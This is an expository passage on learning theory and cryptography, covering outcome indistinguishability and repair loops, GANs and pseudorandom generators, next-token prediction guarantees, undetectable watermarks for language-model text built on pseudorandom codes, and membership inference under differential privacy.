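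Multiaccuracy still allows odd predictions. Suppose everyone's true probability is ½, and the predictor gives each person a fixed prediction of 0 or 1, chosen at random. In any large group chosen beforehand, the average prediction will be close to ½. But a tester with sample access can check whether the outcome matches the prediction. A simulated outcome always matches, while a real one matches half the time, so the tester's advantage is ½.

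Multicalibration rules this out by requiring that, in every group of the collection, about a fraction *v* of the people who receive the prediction *v* have outcome 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the sample-access level if predictions are rounded to *m* values, though the error changes when converting between the two. To guarantee multicalibration within α, the proof requires every test's advantage to be at most α²γ/*m*. For α = 0.1, a smallest group of γ = 1% and ten possible predictions, this bound is 0.00001. For multiaccuracy with the same α and γ, a bound of 0.001 is enough.

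### The repair loop

A successful test also shows how to improve the predictor. Dwork and colleagues use this in a loop:

1. Start with *p*(*x*) = ½ for everyone.
2. Look for a test A in the class whose advantage exceeds ε. Let Δ be the probability that A outputs 1 on real outcomes minus the probability that it does so on simulated ones.
3. For every *x*, add (Δ/2) × (A(*x*, 1) − A(*x*, 0)) to *p*(*x*), and cut off the result at 0 and 1.
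4. Repeat until no test in the class succeeds.

In the example, the test "first group and outcome 1" has Δ = 0.10. The difference A(*x*, 1) − A(*x*, 0) is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the update raises only the first group's prediction, by 0.05 to 0.55. This reduces the advantage to ½ × (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.075. Two more updates raise the prediction to 0.5875 and then to about 0.616, where the advantage is 0.042. That is below ε = 0.05, so this test triggers no more updates. The corresponding test for the second group lowers its prediction to 0.384 in three updates. If the class contains only these two tests, the loop stops with both predictions still wrong by 0.084. A third test, "first group and outcome 1, or second group and outcome 0", would have an advantage of 0.084 and cause further updates.

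To prove that the loop always stops, Dwork and colleagues track the predictor's mean squared error,

φ = E[(*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*))²].

Write *d*(*x*) for A(*x*, 1) − A(*x*, 0). Replacing a simulated outcome with a real one changes the probability of outcome 1 from *p*(*x*) to *r*(*x*), and so changes the probability that A outputs 1 by (*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × *d*(*x*). Averaged over individuals, this is Δ. If we add η*d*(*x*) to every prediction, φ falls by

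2ηΔ − η²E[*d*(*x*)²] ≥ 2ηΔ − η²,

because *d*(*x*) is always −1, 0 or 1. A full step of η = Δ lowers φ by at least Δ², which is more than ε². Cutting off at 0 and 1 can only bring predictions closer to the truth. Since φ starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, there are at most 1/ε² updates, or 400 for ε = 0.05. The half-step in the published loop lowers φ by at least ¾Δ² and gives a bound of 533. Both bounds are generous. A predictor that starts at ½ is never off by more than ½, so φ starts at ¼ or less and a quarter as many updates are enough.

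The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are or how many tests the class contains, but the work within each update depends on the tests. The simplest way to find a successful test is to try them all, and Dwork and colleagues explain that under standard assumptions no method does much better for every class. The loop also needs real data to estimate each test's advantage. If every update uses fresh data, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tests. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces that logarithm with a measure of how flexibly the tests can fit arbitrary patterns. This measure can be finite even for an infinite class.

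### What the stronger levels cost

The final predictor contains the tests used to correct it. At the first two levels, each update adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic. If each test has 1,000 logic gates, 400 updates add about 800,000 gates. In general, for tests of size *s*, a predictor of size proportional to *s*/ε² is enough.

At the oracle level, each test may query the predictor, so a circuit containing the test also needs a copy of the current predictor for each query. If a test makes *q* queries, each update makes the predictor about 2*q* + 1 times larger. With ten queries per test, each update multiplies the predictor's size by about 21, and ten updates multiply it by about 1.7 × 10¹³. Dwork and colleagues bound the final size by *s* × *q*^(O(1/ε²)). At the code level, if the tests' size may grow polynomially with the length of the predictor's code, the bound is doubly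 exponential in 1/ε².

They also prove that much of the computation required at the oracle level is unavoidable if counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe. A clique is a set of people who all know one another. One can count the cliques of *k* people in a social network by counting the cliques of *k* − 1 among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by *k*. Suppose each "individual" is a network paired with a clique size, and the outcome is one bit derived from the correct count. A test can check an answer about cliques of ten with little computation by querying the predictor about cliques of nine. If the predictor passes the tests at every size, it must be right about the largest cliques too, even though each test requires little computation. The full proof also has to correct occasional wrong answers from the predictor.

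For networks of *d* people, these tests run in about *d*³ steps, but any predictor that passes them needs time that grows like *d* to a power proportional to *k*. In cryptography, an imitation usually takes only polynomially more time than the tests it has to pass, whatever it imitates. But at the oracle level, some sources have no efficient imitation that passes even simple tests.

The extra power comes from queries that depend on the individual in question. Dwork and colleagues show that testers who must make all their queries beforehand and keep only a short summary can do no more than testers with sample access. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the algorithm, because a file of past predictions doesn't support the stronger tests.

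### Simulators and the regularity lemma

The loop follows an approach from a 2009 paper by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan. Their complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, as *Supersimulators* (2025) states it, covers any random process, however complex, that gives a yes-or-no answer to each input. If the permitted advantage is fixed, then for every size *s* there is a simulator of size O(*s*) whose answers no test of size up to *s* can tell from the real ones. The name comes from Endre Szemerédi's 1975 regularity lemma, which states roughly that one can divide any large graph into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Both lemmas replace a complicated object with a simple random description that a chosen set of tests can't tell from the original.

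In the 2009 lemma, the simulator is larger than the tests, and there are at least three published arguments that it had to be. But *Supersimulators* proves that a simulator of size *s* can be indistinguishable from its source to tests of size up to *s*¹⁰⁰. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), such simulators were already implicit in the code-access construction, where a test reads the simulator's code and must therefore be larger than it.

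The squared-error argument explains how this is possible if each round of the loop allows tests up to the square of the simulator's current size. Each successful test makes the simulator much larger, but at most 1/ε² tests can succeed, so the loop eventually stops with a simulator that withstands tests larger than itself. Nobody can choose its final size in advance, because that depends on how many rounds the source takes. A simulator that starts at 1,000 gates reaches about 10²⁴ gates after three rounds of squaring. The theorem is important for complexity theory, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build a predictor.

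### Discriminators and generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the same idea to train models that produce data such as images. One network, the generator, converts random numbers into outputs. Another, the discriminator, is a distinguisher whose task is to separate those outputs from real data. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator fails. One might hope that a generator has learned the real distribution if no efficient discriminator can tell its outputs from real data.

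Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that this is false if local pseudorandom generators exist, an assumption Daniely and Vardi also made. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance is less strict than total variation distance, because an output close to a real one counts as only slightly wrong.

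Suppose the target is a uniformly random string of 200 bits and the generator is a local pseudorandom generator with a 100-bit seed. A small network can compute each output bit, and no efficient discriminator has more than a negligible advantage. But the generator has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and fewer than 2⁹⁴ strings differ from a given output in at most 20 bits. So fewer than 2¹⁹⁴ of the 2²⁰⁰ target strings are within 20 bits of at least one output. More than 98% of the target strings therefore differ from every possible output in more than 20 bits.

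Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous outputs and to any target that another simple network can produce, as long as the target doesn't cluster around a limited number of points. The discriminators may be much larger and deeper than the generator, but their output can't change too abruptly when the input changes slightly. The result concerns the true average over the distribution, so more training data wouldn't help.

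In the paper's experiment, a neural network failed to learn to tell the output of a candidate generator proposed by Goldreich from random bits. This is weak evidence that the output is pseudorandom, as the paper acknowledges, because a better discriminator might exist. The paper also shows that its theorem needs an assumption because an unconditional proof that some generator fools even shallow discriminators only slightly larger than its output would settle long-standing questions about the limits of small circuits.

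The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that GAN training finds them. An efficient program will behave almost exactly the same with one of their outputs as with a real one, but someone who uses such a generator to learn which outputs are possible at all could be badly misled.

### Next-token training

Language models are trained, without a discriminator, to give high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in real documents. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask whether this alone makes the longer passages that models write indistinguishable from the training text.

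The distinguisher receives the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, which are either the real continuation or one the model generated. Its advantage is an average over all positions in the document. Many benchmarks fit this description, such as a program that checks whether the steps of a calculation are correct.

One proof concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and update an internal memory. It gives a procedure for choosing a network that works with probability at least 0.9. The procedure picks a model size at random from a large enough range and finds the network of that size with the lowest next-token loss, then does the same for a slightly larger size. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4*k*), it keeps the smaller network. No recurrent distinguisher within a chosen limit on size and running time then has advantage above ε against the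 smaller network.

The proof resembles the repair loop, with next-token loss in place of squared error. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, with advantage *a*. Multiplying the probability of each continuation on which it outputs 1 by e⁻ᵃ, then rescaling, reduces the loss by at least *a*²/(4*k*) per token. A slightly larger network can contain both the old model and the distinguisher, so it can make this correction. If the best larger network doesn't have much lower loss than the smaller one, no such distinguisher can exist, and we can conclude this without searching for distinguishers or knowing what they might test.

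With *k* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693, so the loss can fall by the threshold at most 2,772 times. Among 28,000 candidate sizes, over 90% are therefore followed by an improvement smaller than the threshold, so trying two sizes is usually enough. The required size doesn't depend on the length of the documents. It is proportional to *k*²/ε⁴ times the sum of *k* and the distinguisher's size, or about a million times the size of a large distinguisher in this example, before constant factors.

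The theorem's conditions are far from practice. Training has to find the lowest possible loss for each size, measured on the whole distribution rather than a finite sample, and no known result guarantees that gradient descent does this. The theorem covers recurrent networks, but current language models are mostly transformers. Each test also starts from real text, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a passage late in a document that the model wrote by itself.

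The most serious limitation is running time. To apply the correction one token at a time, the network has to add up the probabilities of every possible continuation of the passage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible passages of *k* = 10 tokens. Cao and Vempala's bound on the model's size is polynomial in *k*, but their bound on its running time is exponential.

Some training text makes this kind of computational overhead unavoidable. For example, some documents might state a large number and then list its prime factors. Someone can write these quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model has to produce the number first, and given a number from a real document, it can continue correctly only by factoring it. A small distinguisher can check the answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the number. If factoring is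 hard, no efficient language model can match such documents, however long it trains. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a model enough time to try every possible list of factors that fits into *k* tokens.

### Passing the tests and being right

A predictor can pass every efficient test and still give everyone the wrong probability. Suppose that in the two-group example, a pseudorandom function with a secret key assigns each person to a group. Without the key, no efficient test can pick out either group, so predicting 0.5 for everyone passes even though each prediction is off by 0.2. Dwork and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and the other half certain to be 0. Efficient observers can't tell which are which, so the best they can do is predict 0.5 for each.

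Hu and colleagues relate a test's advantage against a predictor to the predictor's average error, E|*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)|. No test's advantage can exceed this error, and the largest advantage equals it if the class contains every possible test, including inefficient ones. In the original example, where the groups are visible, the error is 0.20 and the test "first group and outcome 1, or second group and outcome 0" has an advantage of exactly 0.20. For a limited class, the largest advantage may be far below the error. Two predictors can then pass the same tests even though one gives a person 0.5 and the other gives the same person 0.7, and the tests provide no reason to prefer either number.

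Dwork and colleagues show that letting the tester compare the predictions directly with the true probabilities would be too strict a standard. When the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, passing even one simple test requires the predictor to be nearly right about almost everyone, which is often impossible. Nobody could run the test anyway, because only outcomes are observable.

A limited class of tests can still be the right choice. Hu and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must recognise obstructions on the road. If its designers have too little data to make it accurate about everything, they can choose tests that focus on large obstructions such as parked vehicles. They may reasonably prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 for any of these tests over one where both are 0.1, because the first makes more mistakes overall but fewer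 about large obstructions.

Whether a predictor passes also depends on what the records contain. If a new blood test reveals each patient's group, the test "first group and outcome 1" becomes possible, and a prediction of 0.5 for everyone fails it. Dwork and colleagues point out that the repair loop can then continue from the existing predictor with the richer records. Each update still lowers the same squared error, so new measurements can force only a limited number of corrections in total.

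## Can generated text carry a mark that only a key holder can see?

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that a company builds into a model's responses so that it can recognise them later. The marked model has to imitate the unmarked one. Imitation alone is easy, because the company owns the original model and knows the exact probability of every next token. It is harder to imitate the model while adding a pattern that only a key holder can find.

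Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, turned this into a definition with three parts:

- Undetectability: without the key, every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in telling the marked model from the original. The tester may request many responses, choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers, and query the original model for comparison.
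- Soundness: for any text written independently of the key, the probability that a randomly chosen key makes the detector flag it is negligible.
- Completeness: the detector almost always flags the marked model's own text, provided that the model made enough random choices while writing it.

Robustness strengthens completeness by requiring the detector to work even after someone has edited the text.

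An undetectable mark can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that an efficient program can compute, because that program could then tell marked text from unmarked text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, justify such a strict definition this way because nobody can test a model's quality in every possible use. They accept that some noticeable marks may be harmless. Soundness, the requirement that a detector almost never flag text written independently of the key, matters because detectors that judge text by its style have led to false accusations against students. However, soundness doesn't protect a person who quotes marked text.

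### One response or many

A widely used type of watermark uses a key and the last few tokens to choose part of the vocabulary for the model to favour. The same few tokens always lead to the same choice, so an outsider who collects enough text can notice the bias.

Distortion-free watermarks avoid this bias in any single response, which has exactly the same distribution as a response from the unmarked model, but the joint distribution of several responses may differ. For example, if a company uses the same secret list of random numbers for every response, a user who asks for a coin flip 20 times gets the same answer each time. An unmarked model would do this with a probability of only about two in a million.

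The company could store many lists and pick one at random for each response. With 1,000 lists, there is an even chance that two of the first 38 responses use the same one. If the user asks for 100 coin flips each time, those two responses will be identical. The number of responses needed to expose the mark grows only as the square root of the number of lists, but the detector's work grows in proportion to the number of lists, because it has to check the text against each one. Christ and Gunn conclude that an efficient tester can expose every efficient watermark of this kind.

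### Scoring binary tokens

Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme is easiest to follow for a model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. Writing each token in binary converts a real vocabulary to this form, and the model then chooses one bit at a time. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, for example, takes 17 bits per token.

Let *p* be the model's probability that the next bit is 1. The marked model uses the key to compute a number *u* that looks uniformly random between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *u* ≤ *p* and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 with probability *p*, just as the original does.

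The detector recomputes each *u* from the key and gives the bit a score:

- −ln *u* if the bit is 1
- −ln(1 − *u*) if the bit is 0.

Take *p* = 0.7. If *u* = 0.2, the model outputs 1 and the score is 1.61. If *u* = 0.9, it outputs 0 and the score is 2.30. In unmarked text, the bit has nothing to do with *u*, and the score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, a 1 appears only when *u* is at most 0.7, so its score is at least −ln 0.7 = 0.36. A 0 appears only when *u* is above 0.7, so its score is at least −ln 0.3 = 1.20. What remains after subtracting this minimum again averages 1. The average score per bit is therefore

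1 + 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 1.61.

The excess of 0.61 is the entropy of the model's choice in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 100 bits of text, marked text scores about 161 on average, while unmarked text averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that unmarked text reaches 161 is below two in a million. The detector doesn't need *p*, so it doesn't need the prompt or the model.

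With *p* = 0.99, the entropy is only 0.056 nats per bit. For a text of 100 bits, the excess is 5.6, which is less than the standard deviation of 10. Longer text helps because the excess grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only as the square root of length. At 10,000 bits, the excess is 560 and the standard deviation is 100.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) estimates that typical language models produce about one bit of entropy per word. If each word is one token encoded as 17 binary choices, reaching an excess of six standard deviations takes about 1,300 words. Giving common tokens shorter binary codes would reduce the number of words needed.

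The published detector is far stricter. It sets its threshold λ standard deviations above the unmarked average, where λ is the security parameter. For λ = 128, marked text with *p* = 0.7 would reach the threshold only after about 44,000 bits. This threshold lets the proof cover every text, but a practical detector could use a lower one if its operator accepted a small known rate of false alarms.

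### Avoiding reused randomness

The numbers *u* must be new for each response, or the mark will show up in the same way as the repeated coin flips. A pseudorandom function can supply them if each response has its own label *r*. The *j*-th number is then the function's value at (*r*, *j*), so no input repeats. The detector also needs *r*, but the company can't simply write it into the text, because everyone would see it.

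Christ and colleagues use the beginning of the response as the label. The model first chooses its tokens with ordinary randomness and adds up their surprisal, which is log₂(1/*q*) bits for a token of probability *q*. Once the total reaches λ bits, the text so far becomes the label *r*, and the marked part begins. The detector tries every beginning as the label and checks whether the rest scores unusually high.

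With λ = 128, a new response has a chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ of repeating any particular earlier label. After 2⁴⁰ responses, about a trillion, the chance of any repetition is at most about 2⁻⁴⁹. If the function were truly random and no label repeated, the marked responses would have exactly the original distribution. A tester who noticed a difference would therefore break the pseudorandom function, so the scheme requires only that one-way functions exist.

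The drawback is that the beginning of the response carries no mark. Collecting 128 bits takes about 145 binary tokens at *p* = 0.7, or about 128 words at one bit per word. A second version of the scheme starts a new label whenever it has collected enough randomness, so the detector can also recognise a sufficiently long excerpt.

### Why predictable text can't carry the mark

If a model always answers a question in the same way, no scheme can mark that answer undetectably, because any change would be noticeable. High average entropy across a model's answers doesn't guarantee that most of them can be marked. Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that nearly always returns an empty answer and occasionally returns a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but hardly any of its answers can carry a mark.

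*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* measures the empirical entropy of each individual response, which is log₂(1/*q*) for a response of probability *q*. A response with 20 bits of empirical entropy had a probability of about one in a million. At most about a million responses can be that likely or likelier, so a tester can request many millions of responses from the marked and unmarked models and compare how often each one appears. In general, if a scheme regularly marks responses with at most *t* bits of empirical entropy, a tester can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in *t*. A later version of the paper argues that empirical entropy should be expected to grow in proportion to the length of the text, so longer responses are easier to mark.

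However much entropy a response has, a tester with unlimited time could still find the mark by trying every key.

### Codes that look like noise

The scheme described so far is fragile because each label has to survive word for word, along with a long enough passage after it. Shorter labels would survive more edits but repeat sooner. Christ and Gunn avoid this trade-off with a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords are computationally indistinguishable from random strings, but which a key holder can recognise even after someone has changed many of their bits.

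These two properties conflict because error correction normally depends on redundancy, and a random string has none. Applying an ordinary error-correcting code to an encrypted message doesn't help, because anyone can detect the redundancy the code adds.

Christ and Gunn hide the redundancy in secret parity checks. Each check requires a codeword to have an even number of 1s across a small number *t* of positions. With *t* = 3, for example, one check might cover bits 4, 17 and 90. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies all the checks, then flips some of its bits at random. Without this noise, an outsider could collect codewords and find the checks by solving linear equations.

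In a random string, about half of the checks hold. In a codeword where each bit has been flipped with probability η, the share that still holds is

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ.

With *t* = 3 and η = 0.2, a check still holds if none of its bits has flipped (probability 0.512) or if exactly two have (probability 0.096), for a total probability of 0.608. On average, 608 of 1,000 checks hold, compared with 500 for a random string, where the count has a standard deviation of about 16.

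To place a codeword in text, the model lets each codeword bit influence one binary token. Suppose again that *p* = 0.7. If the codeword bit is 1, the model outputs 1. If it is 0, the model outputs 1 with probability 0.4. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall probability of a 1 is still ½(1 + 0.4) = 0.7. The token matches the codeword bit 80% of the time, so writing the text introduces an error rate of 0.2. The signal again almost disappears when the text is predictable. At *p* = 0.99, the match rate is only 51%, and 50.0004% of checks are satisfied for *t* = 3.

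Each response gets a new codeword, but all codewords satisfy the same secret checks, so the detector's running time doesn't depend on how many responses the model has written. The detector also XORs the text with a fixed random string before testing it, because otherwise a text of all zeros would pass every check.

Edits increase the error rate. If someone randomly flips another 10% of the bits in the example, the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.26 and the share of satisfied checks falls to about 55.5%. Longer checks make the signal much weaker. With *t* = 10 and η = 0.2, only 50.3% of the checks hold, and an excess of six standard deviations requires nearly a million checks. But if *t* stays fixed while the codeword grows, an outsider can find the checks in polynomial time by trying every set of *t* positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let *t* grow as the logarithm of the codeword's length.

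### What the codes assume

Christ and Gunn give two versions of the proof that codewords look random, both based on the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN). One assumes that LPN resists attackers who run for up to 2^(O(√*n*)) steps. The other needs only the usual polynomial-time hardness, but adds the assumption that nobody can efficiently detect a short parity check hidden in an otherwise random system.

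The second assumption has had less scrutiny. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that it was false for the parameters in the first version of the paper, and Christ and Gunn changed the parameters. Alrabiah and colleagues noted in 2024 that codewords from every known pseudorandom code could be distinguished from random strings in only slightly more than polynomial time. Codewords may therefore have to be very long to be secure, though this doesn't contradict the proofs.

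A text watermark can be both undetectable and robust to a given kind of error only if pseudorandom codes robust to that kind of error exist. Alrabiah and colleagues show this by imagining that a user asks the watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". The responses must look random, and the detector must recognise them after errors, so the model is itself an encoder for a pseudorandom code.

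### How much editing a mark can survive

Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code tolerates changes to any fixed fraction of bits below one half. This holds even if the editor can produce codewords and chooses the changes after seeing them. No code can do better, because changing half the bits can turn a codeword into a completely random string.

Deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. After some deletions, the blocks are still roughly in place, and most of the majorities can be recovered. For text, the proof also requires that writing the codeword into the response introduces random errors, which roughly means that the response rarely repeats words.

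Later constructions are designed to withstand deliberate insertions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra's code tolerates a very large fraction of them, but only if the vocabulary grows with the security parameter. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) seeks marks that survive a small number of edits even when the editor knows the secret key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) concerns codes that handle the same kinds of error and carry a longer message in each codeword. The basic assumption hasn't changed much. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites the stronger form of LPN as a basis for pseudorandom codes.

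None of these guarantees hold once the text has changed enough. Paraphrasing or translating a response may replace most of its tokens while preserving its meaning. Christ and colleagues prove that users with a fairly strong form of access to the model can remove any undetectable mark, although this may take considerably more effort than using the model normally. A positive detection can therefore be strong evidence that text came from the model, but a negative one is much weaker evidence about who wrote it.

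### Ordinary text has little entropy

The guarantees of robust schemes usually require far more entropy than ordinary text contains. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains that earlier schemes for large vocabularies need a constant fraction of the tokens to have entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 17 bits. Christ and Gunn suggested a shorter binary encoding to avoid this requirement, but it works only if the company knows in advance roughly how often the model will use each token.

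Mazor and colleagues give a scheme that works on long enough passages in which a constant fraction of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy each, whatever the size of the vocabulary. It tolerates random substitutions of nearly half the tokens and relies on the same strong form of LPN as Christ and Gunn's scheme. Mazor and colleagues assume that an editor decides beforehand how to replace each word, for instance with a synonym or a blank, and then makes the replacements at random places.

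When each token has one bit of entropy, half is a natural limit on the share of changed tokens a watermark can survive. Suppose a response is a random sequence of the words "Zero" and "One". By changing up to half of the words, an editor can turn it into at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that flagged all of these would flag an unrelated random sequence at least half the time and so violate soundness (the requirement that it rarely flag unmarked text).

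Mazor and colleagues' extension to random deletions depends on an assumption about the errors that arise when the model writes the codeword into text. They call the assumption's exact form unrealistic, because natural-language tokens are correlated and often predictable. They could drop it with a binary code that tolerates many deliberate substitutions together with many random deletions, but no such code is known. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's original scheme can work with even less entropy, but only on unaltered passages.

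### Marks that anyone can check

If the key is secret, a teacher or newspaper has to ask the company whether a text is marked. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) studies watermarks whose detector anyone can run. The simplest way to allow this is to publish the key. The mark is then no longer undetectable, because everyone can distinguish marked text from unmarked text. According to Christ and colleagues, though, the text remains just as good for every purpose unrelated to the key.

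In some pseudorandom codes, the encoding key is public and the detection key is secret. Only the holder of the detection key can recognise a mark, but anyone can add one, so a mark doesn't prove who produced the text.

Christ and Gunn address this with unforgeable public attribution, a public procedure that identifies which part of a text the model wrote. No efficient user can make it attribute text that the model never produced. They combine it with the robust secret detector because the two serve different purposes. A robust detector should still recognise a response after someone has inserted the word "not", but attribution has to reject the altered sentence because it may say the opposite of what the model wrote.

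A pseudorandom code can encode either a simple mark or a message, so it would also let ordinary-looking text carry hidden messages that only a key holder could detect.

### From theorems to usable sizes

In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how secure Christ and Gunn's code is at realistic lengths. They measured security in bits, where *b* bits means the best attack takes about 2ᵇ operations. Cryptographers commonly aim for 128 bits. For every practical choice of parameters they analysed, the best attack took fewer operations than the claimed security level implied. In one case, detecting the mark took 2²² operations, about four million.

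The attacks assume that the encoding key is public, so they don't directly apply to a company that keeps it secret. Wang and colleagues also propose a safer way to generate keys, and recommend larger parameters. Length is the harder problem, because they find that 128-bit security against all their attacks, including one that removes the mark, requires codewords longer than 2²⁴ bits. Even if each token carried 32 bits, the response would have to be over 500,000 tokens long. The longest output among the language models they considered was 32,768 tokens.

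They also implemented the text scheme on a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using responses of 1,024 tokens. As far as they know, nobody had run it on a real language model before. The main obstacle was that the model's output had too little entropy. They varied the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, even the detector with the secret key couldn't find the mark. At 1.4 it found the mark in 60% of responses, but the text was hard to read and often mixed languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 detection improved, but the text became nearly unreadable.

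The result doesn't rule out better ways of placing codewords in text, such as the one Mazor and colleagues published the following April. Their theorem addresses the low entropy, but it is asymptotic, so it doesn't show that a response of normal length would be long enough. Images are easier to mark because image generators start from a large array of random numbers, and a codeword can determine their signs. Wang and colleagues think practical image watermarks of this kind may be possible, although their attacks also succeeded against an existing one under some settings.

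### Watermarks in use

Probably no deployed text watermark meets the strong definition today, although this is inferred from published research, not from tests of the products. OpenAI, Google and other companies have pledged to mark their models' output, but the pledge doesn't require undetectability. In December 2025, Wang and Shang wrote that no earlier undetectable scheme for text was practical, and they proposed two new schemes. They formally proved undetectability only for the theoretical one. The other, which they tested on language models, detects marks faster and allows more varied responses than an earlier distortion-free method.

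A company that claimed to meet the definition would have to explain how it avoids reusing randomness across responses, state which assumption protects the key, and give parameters that work at the lengths and entropy levels of its real output. It would not be enough to show that readers like marked and unmarked text equally well, or that individual responses have the right distribution.

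## What does a trained model reveal about its training data?

Training data can leave unintended traces in a model, unlike a watermark, which a company adds to its model's text on purpose. Even revealing that a record was in the training set can do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns the diagnosis.

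### The membership game

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that gives the tester as much help as possible. The tester knows every training record except one, and knows that the missing one is either *z* or *z*′. The model's owner chooses between them with a fair coin flip, trains the model and gives it to the tester, who guesses which record the owner used. The tester's advantage is its true positive rate (how often it answers "*z*" when the owner used *z*) minus its false positive rate (how often it answers "*z*" when the owner used *z*′).

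A simple test for whether a record was in the training data computes the model's loss on the record and labels it a member if the loss is low, because training reduces the loss on the training data. However, any good model will have a low loss on a well-known proverb, even if that copy wasn't in its training set. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's loss on the record with that of reference models trained without it.

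### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits all such tests at once. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

The definition places no limit on the tester's computing time. If δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure.

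A bound on the advantage under pure differential privacy takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the true positive rate and *q* the false positive rate. If R is the set of models on which the tester answers "*z*", the definition gives *p* ≤ e^ε*q*. If R is the set on which it answers "*z*′", and S and S′ trade places, the definition gives 1 − *q* ≤ e^ε(1 − *p*). Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + (*p* − *q*) ≤ e^ε(1 − (*p* − *q*)), and so

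*p* − *q* ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

This bound is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. A non-zero δ adds 2δ to the numerator. The first published bound, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), was e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1 and so sets no limit when ε is above 0.69.

The newer bound can't be improved in general. Suppose people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability ¾ and lie otherwise. Each answer is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A tester who believes the answer has an advantage of ¾ − ¼ = ½, which equals the bound, (3 − 1)/(3 + 1). Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that a language model can also reach the bound, even if the tester looks only at the probabilities the model gives to the record's own text.

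The same inequality limits how well anyone can extract a secret from the model. Suppose an attacker could guess a secret in someone's record with probability κ from everything else they know. A model trained with pure differential privacy raises this to at most e^ε · κ. At ε = 2, the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number rises from one in a billion to at most about seven in a billion. For a diagnosis with ten equally likely values, it could rise from 10% to as much as 74%. Che and colleagues make the general point that differential privacy prevents extraction only of secrets that are hard enough to guess beforehand.

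Differential privacy also limits only how much any one record can influence the model. Suppose all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from others. A tester can learn from the model what that hospital's patients are like and use this to recognise members, even if no single record had much influence. Humphries and colleagues prove that the bound on advantage no longer holds when records depend on each other like this. When they used a clustering algorithm to split a dataset into members and non-members, existing tests could identify members perfectly despite differentially private training.

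### Why the advantage can't be negligible

Cryptographers normally require the tester's advantage to be negligible, but a hybrid argument over records shows that no useful model can meet this requirement. Take a dataset of *n* patient records and replace them one at a time with random noise. If a tester had only a negligible advantage at each replacement, its total advantage over all *n* replacements would also be negligible, and a model trained on patient records would look the same to it as a model trained on noise. But a doctor who checks a model's predictions on new patients is an efficient tester. If the two models looked the same to the doctor, the one trained on patient records would be useless, because it would predict no better than the one trained on noise.

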